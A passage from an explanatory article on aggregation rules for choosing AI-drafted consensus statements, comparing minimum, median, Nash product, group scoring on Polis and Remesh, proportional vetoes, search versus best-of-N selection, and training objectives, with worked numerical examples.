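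| Second-lowest score | A | C | Everyone except one person | A lone dissenter |
| Median | A | A | The typical member | Any minority |
| Product, with scores below 0.10 raised to 0.10 | B | B | The result against errors near zero | Differences between very low approvals |

A large finite α is a compromise that gives everyone some weight, but for a group statement it retains much of the minimum's fragility. With the sixth person present, the choice switches from B to A at about α = 2.2, so at α = 5 that person's tiny differences already decide the result. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explores a similar compromise in training a model for many possible preferences. It proves that an average can favour a policy that helps the majority of preferences and harms a small group of difficult ones, whereas that group can determine a pure minimum. Its own objective has a cap and approaches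 the minimum as the cap rises.

**The average of the worst *k* scores** handles a uniformly dissatisfied person better than the minimum does. That person's score is among the worst *k* under every draft, but the other scores come from other people. With *k* = 2, the rule therefore acts like the minimum over the rest of the group, which is why it selects C once the sixth person joins. With two such people, *k* would have to be at least 3. For five people, the average of the worst two also has a smaller standard deviation than the minimum (0.55σ versus 0.67σ).

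**A low quantile**, such as the second-lowest score, goes further and ignores the lowest score completely. In the original group it selects A, as it would without the fifth person. The second-lowest score still falls as the group grows. The integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) puts its expected value 0.50σ below the truth for 5 people and 1.41σ below it for 20. A designer could use a fixed percentage instead of a fixed position, but in a group of five each person is 20% of the members.

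Leaving people out can also make manipulation harder to prevent. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) studies rules that choose a location on a line, try to minimize the longest distance to anyone, and may disregard some people as outliers. The rules are deterministic, use a prediction of the best location, and ensure that nobody gains by lying about their position. Without outliers, such a rule can achieve the optimal distance when the prediction is right and at most twice that distance when it is wrong. With outliers, the paper proves that any such rule that keeps the distance within a fixed multiple of the optimum when the prediction is wrong can produce twice the optimal distance even when the prediction is right. Predicting who the outliers are does not remove this problem.

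**The median** of five ratings stays the same however low the two lowest ratings fall. Bakker and colleagues used the median to check their results, noting that it is more robust to outliers in small samples, and their main conclusions did not change. It suits that purpose because an unusual rating should not decide whether one model is better than another, but it is a poor rule for choosing a statement meant to represent everyone because it does not protect a minority.

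**A floor on scores** raises any score below a chosen value to that value. With a floor of 0.10, the sixth person has the same score for every draft and no longer affects which draft has the highest product. All three drafts tie at a minimum of 0.10, and leximin then selects C. The choice of floor matters, because a floor of 0.20 would raise the fifth person's approval of A enough for A to win on the product. Excluding every draft that someone scores below a threshold is a different rule, and it would let a wrong prediction for one participant eliminate a good draft.

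### Taking uncertainty into account

Better choices require information about how reliable each score is. Tessler and colleagues propose, but do not test, two ways to make aggregation less dependent on mistaken predictions. One is to assign probabilities to each person's possible preferences and choose the statement with the highest expected utility. The other, which they call robust aggregation, uses methods that a few outliers or errors cannot easily sway.

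The expected-utility proposal makes no difference to the average if the scores are already correct expected values, because the expected average equals the average of the expected approvals. It can change the choice under the minimum. Suppose five people's approvals of one draft are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Each person's expected approval is 0.5, but at least one person's approval will probably be 0.3, so the expected minimum is only 0.31. A second draft that everyone is certain to approve of at 0.4 has a higher expected minimum, although each person's expected approval of it is lower.

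Accounting for uncertainty can also reduce the influence of a possible misreading. Suppose all the other scores are correct, but the fifth person's approval of A might really be 0.90 instead of 0.10. If the chance of that exceeds about 12%, A has a higher expected product than B. Just above that threshold, the fifth person is still much more likely to reject A than to accept it, so this calculation protects the group against errors partly by giving less weight to real dissenters.

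For this approach, Tessler and colleagues cite *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014), in which Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia choose the option with the lowest expected loss over all the possibilities consistent with the votes. But Azari Soufiani and colleagues aim to find an objectively correct answer from noisy votes, which they distinguish from satisfying people's subjective preferences. Their method shows how to reason about uncertainty, but it doesn't settle which welfare objective to use. It also needs a predictor that returns more than one number. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes distributional preference learning, which represents preferences with a distribution of scores for each output.

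Shrinkage is a simpler use of the same information. It moves an uncertain score $u$ towards a more reliable value $m$, such as the draft's average:

$$u_{\text{shrunk}}=m+h\,(u-m),\qquad h=\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of true approvals around $m$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction errors. The factor $h$ is near 1 for accurate predictions and near 0 for poor ones. If $h$ is 0.5 for the fifth person and 1 for everyone else, the fifth person's scores become 0.44 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.47 for C. The minimum then selects B instead of C, and the product selects A instead of B.

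Hu and Tang tested instructions that language models had rewritten for themselves and found that shrinkage can correct exaggerated scores well. In one test on 16 items, the winning candidates' measured advantage differed from their advantage on fresh items by 5.0 percentage points, and shrinkage reduced the gap to 0.6 points. But none of the more cautious acceptance rules they tested reliably improved the final result of a complete run.

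Shrinking predicted approval of a group statement towards the draft's average treats people whose approval is poorly predicted as though they agreed more with everyone else. A dissenter who writes in an unfamiliar way therefore loses protection. Shrinking towards the average for people with similar opinions would reduce this problem, but the predictor must first be able to distinguish similar opinions from different ones.

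### Asking the lowest-scored person

The most direct way to find out whether the fifth person dissents or the predictor misjudged them is to ask. The system can ask that person to rate A and B before the group sees a final statement. If the person confirms a low approval of A, the low score should still influence the result. If the person accepts A, the system can correct the score and apply the objective again. Tessler and colleagues suggest asking clarifying questions when the predictor is very uncertain about someone.

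*Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020), the source cited for robust aggregation, offers a method for choosing which questions to ask. It studies elections in which voters have revealed only part of their rankings. For each option, Lu and Boutilier calculate the maximum regret, which is the furthest the option could fall short of the best one under any complete rankings consistent with the known answers. They select the option with the smallest maximum regret. Their method guards against missing information but does not discount extreme answers, so a confirmed dissenter keeps their full influence under the egalitarian rule.

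The same reasoning works with ranges of predicted approval. Suppose each of the fifth person's scores could be off by up to 0.15 and the other four people's scores are exact. C's true minimum could be as low as 0.30 while B's is as high as 0.50, so choosing C risks a loss of 0.20. The possible loss is 0.30 for B and 0.50 for A. C is still the safest choice for the egalitarian objective, but the fifth person's answers about B and C could eliminate the remaining risk. Their answer about A would not help, because A's minimum is at most 0.25, which is below the lowest possible minimum for C.

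Lu and Boutilier similarly choose questions by comparing the current choice with the rival that could beat it by the most, and then asking the voter whose answer could reduce that gap the most. In their experiments, this method often found the best option after voters had revealed a fairly small part of their preferences. For a group of five, one or two extra questions may be enough.

Asking only the lowest-scored person will miss errors in the other direction, such as a dissenter whom the predictor mistakes for a supporter. Showing the leading draft to every member would catch these errors too, but each person would have to give one more rating. Participants may also exaggerate their objections once they realize that a low rating can block a draft.

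## Scoring groups instead of individuals

In a discussion among hundreds of people, going back to everyone with a low score is impractical. A designer can instead sort participants into groups, estimate the share of each group that approves of a statement, and take the product or minimum of those shares. A wrong prediction about one participant then has little effect. Scoring groups is also closer to Rawls's concern with representative positions.

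Two online platforms, Polis and Remesh, already score statements this way. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) notes that Polis informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing and that the United Nations used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya. Participants on both platforms write statements and vote on one another's, but the same scoring works for statements drafted by a language model.

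### How Polis multiplies across groups

Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting records. For each comment, it then estimates every group's rate of agreement as

$$\frac{\text{agrees}+1}{\text{votes}+2}$$

and multiplies the estimates together. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when there are few votes. A group that hasn't voted gets 0.50, three agreements out of three give 0.80, and thirty out of thirty give 0.97. Opposition from a small group counts for less in the same way, since three disagreements give 0.20 and thirty give 0.03.

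Suppose 100 participants form one group of 70 and one of 30, and everyone votes on three comments. The table uses Polis's estimates for both the product and the minimum.

| Comment | Agree, out of 70 | Agree, out of 30 | Overall agreement | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 68 | 4 | **72%** | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| E | 30 | 29 | 59% | **0.40** | 0.43 |
| F | 42 | 18 | 60% | 0.35 | **0.59** |

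Comment D has the highest overall agreement because the large group likes it. F has slightly more supporters than E and a much higher minimum, but the product selects E, which most of the large group does not support.

More generally, Blair and colleagues prove that if the total number of supporters is fixed, the minimum is highest when both groups have the same rate of agreement, while the product is highest when both groups contain the same number of supporters, or as close to that as their sizes allow. Without the added 1 and 2, E's product is (30 × 29)/(70 × 30). The denominator is the same for every comment, so the product ranks comments by how many pairs they have with one supporter from each group. E has 870 such pairs and F has 756.

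This gives each member of the small group more influence than each member of the large one. A designer who doesn't want that can weight the groups by size, raising the large group's rate to the power 0.7 and the small group's to the power 0.3 before multiplying. F then wins with 0.60, against 0.55 for E and 0.54 for D. Assigning everyone their group's rate and applying the Nash objective to all 100 people gives the same result. Blair and colleagues use such size weights across the whole family of objectives.

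### Remesh's minimum includes predicted votes

On Remesh, a moderator asks open questions, and participants write answers and vote on other people's answers. The organizers usually define the groups in advance, for example by age, religion or political party. An answer's score is the lowest rate of agreement among the groups.

With hundreds of answers, each participant can vote on only a small fraction of them. Remesh trains a model on the votes people cast to predict the rest, and counts both actual and predicted votes in each group's agreement rate, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Suppose 20 of a group's 100 members vote on an answer and 14 agree, and the model predicts that 48 of the other 80 would agree. The group's rate is then 62%, but four fifths of the votes behind it are predictions. Random errors in those predictions will largely cancel, but if the model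 overestimates agreement among the 80 by 10 percentage points, the group's rate will be 8 points too high.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used this minimum to develop guidelines for AI assistants on three topics. For each topic, they recruited at least 1,500 people in the United States for around $10,000. In a first dialogue, 250 to 300 people gave answers, and GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest minimum into draft clauses. The organizers selected clauses and revised them with feedback from experts and a second dialogue. About 1,000 people then voted on the finished guidelines.

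| Guidelines | Overall support | Support in the lowest segment |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% |

The second column shows the lowest figure among 19 segments defined by age, gender, religion, race, education or party. The guidelines on vaccines had broad support even though the US public was so divided, but the study had no comparison group, so clauses selected by overall agreement might have done just as well.

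Noise may explain part of the gap between the two columns. Each segment had at least 100 people, and a support rate near 75% in a segment of 100 has a standard error of about 4 points. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference between Democrats (87%) and Republicans (72%) on vaccines. Each segment was defined by a single characteristic, so support could have been lower among people with a particular combination, such as older Republican women.

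Konya and colleagues themselves criticized the minimum for ignoring the size of segments and depending entirely on the least agreeable one. They proposed a weighted average of the segments' agreement rates $a_j$, with weights

$$w_j=e^{-\lambda(a_j-b)}\,s_j^{\,\beta}$$

where $s_j$ is the segment's share of the population and $b$ is the lowest rate in any segment. Setting λ = 0 and β = 1 gives overall agreement, while β = 0 and a very large λ give the minimum. Between these extremes, the formula can penalize a statement for gaining support. Take two segments with β = 0 and λ = 10, one of which has 40% agreement. If agreement in the other rises from 50% to 90%, the score falls from 0.43 to 0.40, because that segment's weight shrinks faster than its agreement grows. The size-weighted family used by Blair and colleagues doesn't have this problem.

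### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The project used the minimum because the sides were likely to be unequal in number and the organizers did not want to turn people away to balance them. Under the minimum, a side's influence doesn't depend on how many of its members take part.

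The organizers first had to define the groups. Dividing participants into Israelis and Palestinians risked marginalizing Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either group. The organizers therefore treated them as a third group, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

Inferred votes helped select participants' statements. A language model condensed these statements, and human experts reviewed the results. Participants then voted on every final statement, and the agreement figures from this vote include no inferred votes. All five demands to world leaders had at least 90% agreement in each group, and all five messages to residents of the region had at least 84%. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, so these figures do not describe Israelis and Palestinians in general.

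The project also found that when there are many demographic subgroups, scoring by the minimum can exclude a good statement because of one mistaken prediction of low agreement. To reduce this risk, the organizers added statements found by the Community Notes algorithm, which the social media platform X uses to find notes that people with opposing views rate as helpful. The algorithm estimates a statement's appeal separately from its slant, without using preset groups.

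The second weakness is that groups agree more easily on bland statements than on concrete ones. Among the messages to residents, a demand to end the occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest minimum, at 84%. Participants also ranked the messages, and with each group weighted equally, this demand came second. Recognition of both peoples' right to self-determination had the highest minimum, at 96%, but came fourth. A designer who selects only by the minimum may therefore pass over statements that participants consider more important.

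A statement with the highest minimum may also lack broad support, as C does in the five-person example. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that a statement can count as bridging preset groups without representing the participants as a whole.

### Less noise, but hidden dissent

Grouping greatly reduces the effect of prediction errors. Suppose 100 people each have a true approval of 0.70, and the predictor adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each score. The table shows the expected value of the lowest group average.

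| Number of groups | People in each | Expected lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.45 |

The minimum is nearly unbiased with four groups, but with twenty, each group is much smaller, and a good part of the noise that affects a minimum over individuals returns. Grouping also doesn't help with errors that a group's members share, for example if the predictor misreads a dialect that most of them write in.

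Averaging within groups hides dissent as well as errors. In the five-person example from earlier sections, the fifth person's predicted approval is 0.10 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.45 for C. The next table shows the scores that result from dividing the five people into groups in different ways, averaging approval within each group, and then combining the averages.

| Grouping | Product selects | Minimum selects |
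|---|---|---|
| Everyone separate | B | C |
| First four together, fifth alone | B | C |
| First and fifth together, other three together | A | B |
| First two together, other three together | A | A |

In the last row, the fifth person's 0.10 for A is averaged with two scores of 0.95, giving their group a score of 0.67 for A, which hides their objection. Whoever assigns the fifth person to a group can make the minimum rule choose any of the three statements without changing any individual scores.

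Grouping therefore makes most sense for large discussions in which the important disagreements are between groups. It is of little use to a committee of five whose members must all accept the text, because a group large enough to reduce the effect of an error in one member's predicted approval also reduces the effect of one member's objection.

### Who draws the groups

Preset groups are easy to inspect and challenge, but the organizers may miss the division that matters. Polis instead derives groups from the votes. It fills in each missing vote with the average for that comment and places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes. The k-means algorithm then divides the map into compact clusters.

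This method still involves choices that affect the result. Polis considers between two and five groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, points out that Polis cannot return a single group, so it divides even people who broadly agree. Each update also starts from the previous grouping, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the groups.

Blair and colleagues found that the clustering method can change a comment's score when they reproduced Polis's scores for a conversation with 371 comments. Using Polis's own groups, they matched its scores almost exactly. When they instead clustered the final votes in one step, their ranking was still similar to Polis's overall, with a correlation of 0.93, but one comment's score differed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, also acknowledges that the metric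 can vary significantly with the groups.

The number of groups can also change the winner. Suppose Polis divides the group of 70 into two groups of 35 that vote identically. The large group's rate now counts twice in the product. E's score falls to 0.18 and F's to 0.21, so F wins although nobody has changed their vote. The minimum is less sensitive to this kind of split. Without Polis's added votes, it stays the same if the two halves vote alike and cannot rise if they differ.

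Polis's method can produce odd results on real votes too. Blair and colleagues applied it to ballots from the 2007 French presidential election on which 2,836 voters could approve of any number of the 12 candidates. The method ranked François Bayrou, a centrist, 11th, even though 47% of voters, drawn from across the political spectrum, approved of him.

Their alternative uses many divisions instead of one. To score a comment, they take each of the other comments in turn and divide participants into those who agree with it and those who don't. For each division, they calculate a score across the two groups, such as the minimum, and then average the results. Bayrou came first under this method. One version is equivalent to counting pairs of people who support the comment, weighting each pair by how often its members disagree about other comments. It keeps the logic of Polis's product without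 fixed groups.

Rankings based on many divisions are also less affected by missing votes. In the Polis datasets that Blair and colleagues examined, the median share of possible votes that participants had cast was only 15.5%. Blair and colleagues hid votes from the French data, imitating how Polis chooses which comments to show. At low voting rates, Polis's ranking was negatively correlated with the ranking it produced from the complete data, while the rankings based on many divisions remained stable.

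An approval predictor could apply this method to candidate statements by using the other drafts to divide the group. The drafts would then have to reflect the disagreements that matter. Several near-copies of one draft would give that draft's division extra weight, and a platitude would divide people for reasons mostly unrelated to the issue.

### Blocking power in proportion to size

Another way to protect minorities is to give every coalition of participants some power to block a statement. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose this using the proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition that makes up a share $t$ of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it, and these make up more than a share $1-t$ of all alternatives. For a coalition of 30%, that means more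 than 70% of the alternatives. The core is the set of statements that no coalition can block.

The table shows what this means for five people choosing among 16 drafts.

| People in the coalition | Drafts they must all prefer to the one they block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |

A single person can always block their three least-liked drafts. Larger coalitions can block more, provided that their members agree on enough alternatives.

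A simple procedure finds a statement in the core. Participants take turns removing their least-liked remaining draft until only one is left, which takes 15 removals, or three each. The order of turns can affect which draft survives, but no coalition can block the survivor, by the same argument that Chooi and colleagues use for their algorithm. For large populations, Chooi and colleagues sample both statements and people, and the number of samples needed for an approximate result doesn't depend on the population's size.

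Like the Schulze method, the procedure uses only rankings. It also limits the effect of an error in one participant's predicted ranking, because each ranking can directly remove only three of the 16 drafts.

This protection is weak when there are few alternatives. If A, B and C are the only drafts, the fifth person prefers B and C to A, which is two thirds of the alternatives, but would need to prefer more than 80% to block A. The other four can block both B and C, so only A is left.

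The outcome also depends on what the language model tends to write. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that produces a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and people see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the Schulze method used by the Habermas Machine selects the insult. Under the proportional veto core, even a small minority can block the insult. But if nearly every draft favours the majority's position, a minority can use its vetoes only to remove the drafts it finds worst.

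Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on 100 simulated people and 100 statements for each of six political topics. They gave each rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then measured how much harder blocking would have to be before the chosen statement was safe from every coalition in the full population. On abortion, this gap was 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.0075 for the Borda count, 0.0108 for Schulze and 0.0609 for a random choice. Choosing the statement ranked first by the most people did worse than a random choice, at 0.0865.

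The veto-based rule's success is unsurprising because it was designed to meet this standard. The Borda count's result is more interesting because, although the Borda count is associated with the average, it came closest to the veto-based rule among the standard voting rules on all six topics. At least in these simulations, where a language model supplied all the preferences, it usually chose statements that minorities had little power to block.

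## Selecting, searching and training with each objective

The veto procedure and the other rules so far choose among existing drafts. A welfare objective can also be used earlier, while a language model is writing the statement or being trained.

| | Selection | Search | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the objective acts | After the drafts are complete | At each step of the writing | Before the group has a question |
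| How to change the objective | Recalculate one number per draft | Write the statement again | Train the model again |
| Statements within reach | Those in the pool | Those the search tries | Those the trained model tends to write |
| Approval scores needed | For complete drafts | For unfinished text | For many groups and questions |

### Selecting from a pool of drafts

Selection is the easiest of the three to inspect. With five people and 16 drafts, the approval predictor returns 80 scores, and a designer who keeps them can see which draft wins under each objective without generating more drafts. In its 2022 study, DeepMind applied its objectives by reranking 16 drafts.

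Even a few extra drafts can raise the predicted minimum approval. Fish, Gölz and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice*, collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion, including a short statement from each person. For 1,000 random groups of four, OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote drafts meant to maximize the lowest approval in the group. A single draft had a higher predicted minimum than all four members' own statements in 61% of groups, and the best of four drafts did in 79%. The same predictor was used to pick the best draft and to evaluate it, so some of the improvement probably comes from chance errors in its predictions.

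Selection can only choose among statements the model has drafted, so switching from the average to the minimum cannot add a proposal that every draft omits. Suppose 2% of a model's drafts include a proposal that matters to the worst-off participant. A pool of 16 drafts then has a 28% chance of containing at least one such draft, and a pool of 50 has a 64% chance. Reaching 95% takes 149 drafts.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives some evidence that language models leave minority views out. For each of two questions, 1,000 people in the US wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Language models summarized the opinions, and a judge model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1. Every model represented people less well if they thought their opinion was in the minority. The gap was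 up to 0.08 on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality. People whose reasoning was unusual, judging by the text of their opinions, were also less well represented, by 0.03 and 0.04 on average. Random groups of the same size differed by at most 0.002.

The judge's scores match human ratings only moderately, and the judge may understand unusual opinions less well, which would distort the gaps. A summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave out more than a statement for five people does. But if the same bias affects a pool of drafts, it will harm the egalitarian objective most, because that objective benefits most from a draft that addresses a lone dissenter.

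A designer can widen the pool by asking for drafts on behalf of different subgroups and then scoring every draft for the whole group. Fish and colleagues did something similar by dividing participants into clusters with similar views, and also by picking people at random and grouping each with their nearest neighbours in sets of five or ten. They expected the smaller sets to produce more specific statements.

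They had first tried a simpler method, using a single prompt that asked GPT-4o to maximize the approval of, for example, the 20th most favourable person. The drafts changed too little when the number in the prompt changed. The newer models that Du tested applied a stated rule correctly, but they were given everyone's ratings. When the input is written opinions, calculating the objective is safer than asking a model to aim for it.

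Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, studied how minorities are affected when a model fails to generate the best possible statement. They consider slates of several statements, in which any group that is large and united enough should have a statement that represents at least one of its members well. If the model's statement always wins at least half as many supporters as the best possible one would, and there are no other errors, the minimum group size their guarantee covers doubles, so small minorities lose protection first.

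### Applying the objective while writing

Blair and Larson apply the egalitarian objective to unfinished text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson assign each participant a copy of the model, prompted with that person's opinion and instructed to write only from that point of view. They treat the probability that the copy gives a token as the person's approval of that token, and multiply these probabilities across the statement to get the person's approval of the whole.

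Blair and Larson illustrate this with one person who wants solar power and another who wants nuclear power. The statement begins "We should", and the possible continuations have these probabilities:

| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | **0.56** |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
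| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diverse portfolio wins here on the average and the product as well.

A real statement has too many possible continuations to list. Even with only two options for each token, a 50-token text has more than a quadrillion versions, so Blair and Larson use two approximate methods. **Beam search** keeps a few unfinished statements at a time. It extends each by several possible tokens, adds up the log-probabilities separately for each participant, and keeps the versions whose lowest total is highest. **Lookahead** keeps one unfinished statement. Before adding a token, it tries all short continuations and takes the first token of the one with the highest minimum. Looking ahead helps when a good compromise starts with a phrase that some people dislike and qualifies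 it later.

Search, like selection from a pool, is limited by the candidates available. A base model prompted with everyone's opinions proposes the tokens, so the search never reaches phrases to which that model assigns low probability. Each extra token also lowers the total log-probability, which favours short statements.

### How search compared with selection

The main test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, with four or five opinions on each. All the methods except the original Habermas Machine used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Blair and Larson scored each statement by its highest perplexity across participants, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

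| Method | Worst-case perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search, keeping 4 versions | 2.87 |
| Lookahead, 4 tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best-of-4 selection | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, run by prompting Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

These figures show that beam search optimizes its own target well, since it minimizes something very close to worst-case perplexity. Best-of-4 selection also used perplexity, but it could choose from only four complete drafts. The Habermas Machine does not optimize for low perplexity, and a different model wrote the original statements, which may be why Llama predicted them poorly.

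Low perplexity is also weak evidence of approval. Blair and Larson compared perplexity with the ratings 42 people had given to five statements about abortion. They describe the correlation as "somewhat low" even when the model saw each person's full opinion, and it was lower when the model saw only part of it.

One published statement shows how far likelihood and approval can diverge. Five people answered the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?" Two said yes, two said no, and one thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The beam-search statement begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which contradicts two of the five. Yet beam search had the lowest average worst-case perplexity on this question, at 3.22.

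Perplexity can miss such a contradiction because it averages over all the tokens, which dilutes a strong reaction to one word. Suppose a participant's copy gives every token in a 40-token statement a probability of 50%, for a perplexity of 2. If it instead gives the word "not" a probability of 1%, the perplexity rises to only 2.2. Blair and Larson found that prompted copies do react at the right word. For a user who favours stricter gun laws, for example, swapping "less strict" for "more strict" had its largest effect on that word.

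Blair and Larson's appendix has a more demanding comparison, on five questions with fewer than five opinions each. This time Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements. Llama also measured their perplexity, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the worst rank each method received for any participant, averaged over the questions and three runs of each.

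| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | **7.43** | **7.58** | **3.33** |
| Best-of-10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best-of-5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Beam search beats best-of-10 when scored by Gemma, the model it optimized against, but loses even to best-of-5 when scored by Llama. Best-of-50 does clearly better under the separate judge. Keeping eight versions during beam search instead of four did not help. Perplexity on Gemma rose from 7.84 to 12.56, probably because the search discarded promising beginnings too early.

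The ranking of methods could change, because it is based on only five questions and the judge is another language model. For now, generating a few dozen drafts and selecting among them is simpler and better supported than search. Best-of-N improved little beyond 20 drafts. A predictor trained on complete statements may be unreliable halfway through a sentence, so search could become more attractive with a better measure of approval for unfinished text.

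### Lotteries and the core

Blair and Larson also have a method based on the Nash objective. It produces a lottery, which gives each statement a probability of being the one published. If $p(s)$ is the probability of statement $s$, person $i$'s expected approval is

$$U_i(p)=\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(s)$$

and the method chooses the lottery with the highest product of expected approvals.

This lottery is always in the **core**, which means that no coalition can do better with its proportional share of the probability. A coalition of $k$ people out of $n$ can block a lottery $p$ if there is another lottery $q$ for which

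$$\frac{k}{n}\,U_i(q)\ge U_i(p)$$

for every member, with a strict inequality for at least one. In other words, the members take $k/n$ of the probability, spend it on statements they like, and count the rest as worth nothing to them.

Suppose Ann fully approves of a solar statement and not at all of a nuclear one, while Ben has the opposite view. Each person's approval of a compromise is 0.4.

| Choice | Ann | Ben | Product | Who can block it |
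|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ben |
| Nuclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ann |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Ann or Ben |
| 50% solar, 50% nuclear | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.25** | Nobody |

Ann and Ben each control half of the probability, which gives them an approval of 0.5 if they assign it to their favourite. Either can therefore block the compromise. Neither can improve on the 50–50 lottery by acting alone, and they can't improve on it together because no lottery gives them a total approval above 1.

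The general proof is short. If $p$ has the highest product, it also has the highest sum of logarithms, so moving a tiny amount of probability from $p$ to any other lottery $q$ cannot raise that sum. Differentiating gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(p)}\le n$$

If a coalition of $k$ people could block $p$ with $q$, each member's ratio in this sum would be at least $n/k$, and at least one would be higher. The coalition's ratios alone would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible.

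The proof does not carry over to choosing one fixed statement, because there is then no way to move a small amount of probability. In Ann and Ben's case, all three fixed statements can be blocked, so no rule for picking one of them could satisfy the core. The lottery is also fair only before the draw. Afterwards, either Ann or Ben is left with a statement they completely reject. A lottery is therefore poorly suited to choosing a group's single public position, but more reasonable for a group that issues many statements.

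Sometimes a fixed statement does pass the test. In the five-person example, the lottery with the highest product gives B a probability of 100%. The first four people can block C, because assigning their 80% share to A is worth 0.76 to each of them, compared with 0.50 under C. But nobody can block A. The test protects people in proportion to their numbers, so one person in five gets very little protection. The fifth person's approval of A is only 0.10, and assigning a 20% share to C would be worth even less to them, at 0.09.

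Blair and Larson confirmed the theory in a simulation with 81 possible statements. As participants' preferences became more polarized, coalitions could block the statement with the highest total approval by larger margins, but they could never block the Nash lottery. For texts of realistic length, the method can only consider a limited set of statements, and the guarantee holds only within that set. Blair and Larson prove that the loss has no upper limit if this set leaves out a statement that everyone likes. With a ready-made pool of 16 drafts, standard optimization software can easily find the lottery.

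### Whose approval drives each training step

Training changes the model's parameters so that it tends to write statements with higher scores. Let $V_i$ be person $i$'s expected approval of what the model writes, and let θ (theta) stand for the parameters. A small gain for person $i$ carries a weight proportional to $V_i^{-\alpha}$, as in the exchange rates between people, so a small training step should move θ in the direction of

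$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{-\alpha}\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial\theta}$$

Training moves the parameters towards statements that each person likes, with weights that depend on the objective. The utilitarian objective weights everyone equally, the Nash objective weights each person by $1/V_i$, and the egalitarian objective counts only the person with the lowest approval. If four people each have an expected approval of 0.80, the fifth person's share of the total weight is as follows:

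| Objective | Fifth person at 0.20 | Fifth person at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 20% | 20% |
| Nash | 50% | 33% |
| Egalitarian | 100% | 100% |

The Nash objective gradually reduces the fifth person's priority as their approval rises. The egalitarian objective gives that person full priority until somebody else becomes worst off, then shifts all of it to the new person. Suppose two people are at 0.50 and 0.51, and each step raises the lower one by 0.03 and lowers the other by 0.02. The approvals go to 0.53 and 0.49, then to 0.51 and 0.52. Both rise slowly over repeated steps, but successive updates pull the model in opposite directions. The Nash objective has a different problem near zero, where a person at 0.01 has 80 times the weight of a person at 0.80.

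A developer also has to decide whether to combine expected approvals or to score each statement separately. The two methods are equivalent for the average but not for the product or the minimum. If a model writes Ann's solar statement half the time and Ben's nuclear statement the other half, each of them has an expected approval of 0.5. The product is then 0.25, which is higher than the compromise's 0.16. If the developer scores each statement separately, the solar and nuclear statements each have a product of zero, so the compromise wins. A developer who wants every statement to be a compromise should therefore score statements separately.

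### Training for several parties

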